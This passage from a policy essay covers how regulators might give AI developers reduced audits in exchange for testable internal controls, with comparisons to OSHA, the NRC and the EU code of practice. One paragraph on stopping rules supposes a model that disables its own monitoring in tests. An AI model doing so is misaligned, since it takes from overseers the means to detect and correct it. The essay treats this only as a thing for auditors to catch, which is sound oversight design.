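A regulator also has to decide how to respond when a developer breaks the rules. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, describe its options as a pyramid. Officials resolve most cases at the base through persuasion. The higher levels are, in order, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when the company begins to cooperate.

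Starting gently makes sense because companies have mixed motives. Those that care mainly about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades, but a regulator that begins with punishment insults people who were trying to comply and can lead a whole industry to resist. People also tell friendly inspectors more. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, safety directors at coal mines took inspectors aside to point out hazards that head office wouldn't pay to fix. A nursing-home administrator said of inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." The safety team at an AI company may sometimes feel the same way.

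The pyramid needs intermediate penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that an agency with one drastic power often can't use it, because closing a business over a modest violation would be politically impossible. American AI regulation has this problem. Illinois can seek a fine that a large developer would hardly notice, while in June 2026 the federal government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Withdrawing credit would fit between the two, since it would cost the developer $60 million in the example and could be reversed nine months later.

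The evidence for the lowest steps is weak. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a survey of 96 Australian agencies, which identified some with enormous powers that they hardly ever used, but the data weren't enough to determine whether those agencies achieved more than others. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one more fine for water pollution cut the violation rate across a state by about two-thirds the following year, while sanctions that didn't involve money had no detectable effect. So a warning letter may achieve little unless other companies have recently paid a fine.

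Dealing with repeat offenders is also expensive. Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that a regulator has to repeatedly impose costly penalties on frequent violators to keep its threats credible, but seldom has to penalize firms that rarely violate. A regulator that gives credit to some developers should use part of its savings to pay for lawyers as well as auditors.

Escalation can also backfire if the people facing it think the rule is wrong. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesises that the approach works best when a regulator can align the law with people's sense of right and wrong. This gives regulators a reason to settle what an ambiguous sentence in a developer's framework means before punishing anyone for breaking it.

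### Three schemes in use

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run the Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. A workplace applies, and OSHA staff visit to examine how it manages safety. To reach the top tier, its injury rate must also be below the average for its industry. OSHA then removes the site from its routine inspection list, though it still investigates complaints and serious accidents. Staff return to top-tier sites every three to five years.

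Official reviews found that OSHA was better at admitting sites than at removing them. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that OSHA's checks did not ensure that only qualified sites took part. Some sites had kept their status after workers died, and the files didn't show how programme staff had responded. The office also found that OSHA had not properly assessed whether the programmes worked. In 2013, the Labor Department's inspector general found that about 13% of participants had injury rates above their industry's average or had been cited for safety violations.

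Another drawback of using injury rates as an entry test is that it rewards a workplace for recording fewer injuries as well as for having fewer. An AI regulator that gave developers credit for having few incidents would encourage them to stop looking for incidents.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, took a safer approach when it set up its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. Every plant received the same baseline of inspections, however good its record. Each quarter, plants reported figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors graded their own findings by risk, from green to red. Worse results brought extra inspections and meetings with senior officials, and the last step was an order to shut down.

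Even that baseline was not enough at Davis-Besse, which the NRC had regarded as a good performer until workers found the hole in its reactor lid in 2002. The indicators tracked events such as shutdowns, and slow corrosion of the lid wouldn't cause such an event until very late. An AI developer's indicators could likewise look excellent while a safeguard that nobody measures is switched off.

The European Commission gives companies credit for signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In guidance from July 2025, it said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission may also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

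This is partly reasonable, because signatories agree to send the AI Office documents that make them easier to supervise. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. But the favourable treatment begins before anyone has tested the company's controls. Without an inspection schedule, a signatory also can't judge how likely it is to lose that treatment, so K may add little to deterrence.

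### Four controls an outsider can test

Ayres and Braithwaite also suggest how to use a company's own inspectors. Each company would write its own rules, an agency would approve them, and breaking them would be illegal. If managers overruled the internal inspectors, the company's compliance director would have to tell the agency or face prosecution. Government inspectors would mainly check that the internal group was independent and tough enough. The state AI laws already bind developers to rules they wrote themselves, but no official has to approve those rules first. A duty to report when managers overrule internal inspectors would be easy to add and would reveal disagreements that outsiders rarely see.

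An AI company's internal inspectors could be an audit team that checks whether its risk management works. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that such a team reports directly to the board, not to senior managers, so that directors know how far to trust what executives tell them. The team could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company is serious about its promise to pause development. No frontier developer seemed to have such a team when Schuett was writing. The companies that signed the White House Accord have since promised one, but the National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

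Insiders can catch things a visiting inspector would miss. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a medical director at a drug company who suspected that a scientist had run 10 trials and invented another 90. The director could quietly check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug the scientist had used.

An outside auditor can test the internal audit team by examining a sample of the systems the team reviewed. If the auditor finds ten serious faults and the team had told the board about only two, the team is either weak or under pressure. The auditor should also find out who sets the team leader's pay, and compare draft reports with the versions that reached the board. A company could fake this control by hiring able auditors and assigning them to travel expenses instead of AI systems. Schuett warns that managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that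 few people know both auditing and AI.

A protected whistleblower channel lets employees report concerns without going through their manager. An auditor can test it by having a volunteer submit a realistic complaint, telling only the board about the test, and timing how long the complaint takes to arrive. The auditor can also check what happened to the pay and jobs of people who complained over the previous two years. Former employees may be the most useful witnesses, if no confidentiality agreement stops them from talking. A company could fake the channel by sending complaints back to the manager concerned, or by disguising retaliation as a reorganisation.

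Tamper-evident records make later changes visible. Each log entry carries a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so altering one entry would change every code after it. If the developer sends the latest code to the regulator each day, it can't change earlier entries undetected. An auditor can recalculate the codes, then have someone switch off a test safeguard at a random moment and see whether the log shows it. But a tamper-evident record can still be false when it is first written, and a developer could do something forbidden on a machine that keeps no log. The auditor should therefore compare the records with something the developer's staff don't control, such as a cloud provider's bills.

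A pre-set stopping rule specifies a test result at which work must stop and who may restart it. Suppose a company promises to halt internal use of a model if the model disables its own monitoring in more than one test out of 1,000. An auditor can rerun the test, check computing records to see whether use stopped, and apply the rule to earlier models to see whether it would have stopped any of them. A company can most easily fake a stopping rule by setting a limit that no model will reach or by not running the test. Schuett also points out that because a pause is so expensive, the people involved have strong incentives to find their safeguards adequate. A rule should earn credit only if the company has filed it with the regulator and can't loosen it without, say, 90 days' notice.

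### When credit should end

Several signs should prompt an extra audit, even though each may have an innocent explanation. Reported incidents may fall sharply after a developer earns credit, while outside complaints stay the same. The developer may admit only trivial violations, or ask to loosen a stopping rule shortly before a new model would trigger it. Its head of internal audit may leave soon after a critical report.

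Other events should end the credit automatically:

- An audit finds a serious violation that the developer knew about and had not reported.
- The developer makes a false statement to the auditor or the regulator.
- It can't explain a gap in its records.
- Managers punish an employee for raising a concern, or keep the concern from the board.
- A test reaches a pre-set stopping point and the work continues.

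Automatic rules are better than discretion here because $60 million is worth lobbying for, and OSHA's experience shows how easily a status can remain in place after the reasons for granting it are gone. Credit should also lapse after a takeover, or when a developer trains a much more capable model, until an auditor has tested the controls again. Otherwise the developer would keep credit it earned under different owners or with a less dangerous model.

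The events must be clear enough that an honest developer can avoid them. If one audit in ten wrongly reported a violation, the audit rate needed to deter credited developers would rise from 0.25 to 0.31, because complying would no longer reliably protect their credit. A quick appeal to someone outside the regulator would help, as long as the credit stayed suspended during the appeal.

A developer that loses its credit should be able to earn it back by passing a new audit after the nine months. A permanent ban would leave the developer with nothing further to lose, and auditors would have to keep inspecting it at the higher rate indefinitely.

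### The case against any credit

In *Rewards and Regulation*, Braithwaite (2002) argues that rewards are less useful in regulation than in markets, because firms are more likely to game a regulator's rewards, and that punishment works better. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite is more open to positive measures and describes encouraging industry leaders to raise their standards and then pull laggards up behind them. Both points could apply to AI, since a good safety team would use credit for internal controls to win arguments with its managers, while a cynical company would look for the cheapest way to qualify.

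A more serious objection is that one missed violation could contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose the regulator thinks K is $60 million, but it is really $20 million. Deterrence then requires an audit rate of 0.33, so a strategic developer violates if the rate is 0.25. If a violation does $40 million of harm and audits catch one in eight in time, the average loss is $35 million, while the lower audit rate saves $300,000. The regulator would have to be more than 99% sure of its estimate to justify the cut, or more than 99.9% sure if the harm were $1 billion. Nobody can estimate the value of credit that precisely, so saving money is a poor reason to audit dangerous activities less.

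The best reply is that a regulator short of auditors has to choose which developers to audit. Suppose there are 12 developers and enough competent auditors for only four audits a year. If the regulator treats every developer alike, the audit rate is 0.33, which deters no strategic developer in the example. If eight developers earn credit, the regulator can audit them at a rate of 0.25 and the other four at 0.4. This takes 3.6 audits a year and gives all 12 a reason to comply. But if K is really $20 million, the same plan needs about 4.3 audits, more than the four available.

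The regulator can limit that risk by excluding some subjects from credit. It could audit bioweapon safeguards and the security of model weights at the full rate for every developer, and reduce audits only for failures that leave good records and do limited harm, such as late publications or incomplete risk summaries.

Where there are enough auditors, a regulator can offer credit without cutting audits. With K at $60 million and the audit rate still at 0.4, audits would deter violations worth up to $32 million to the developer, instead of $20 million. Illinois will require an audit every year anyway. If it let developers with tested controls skip a notice period that others had to observe before release, the largest violation its audits could deter would rise from $50 million to $80 million.
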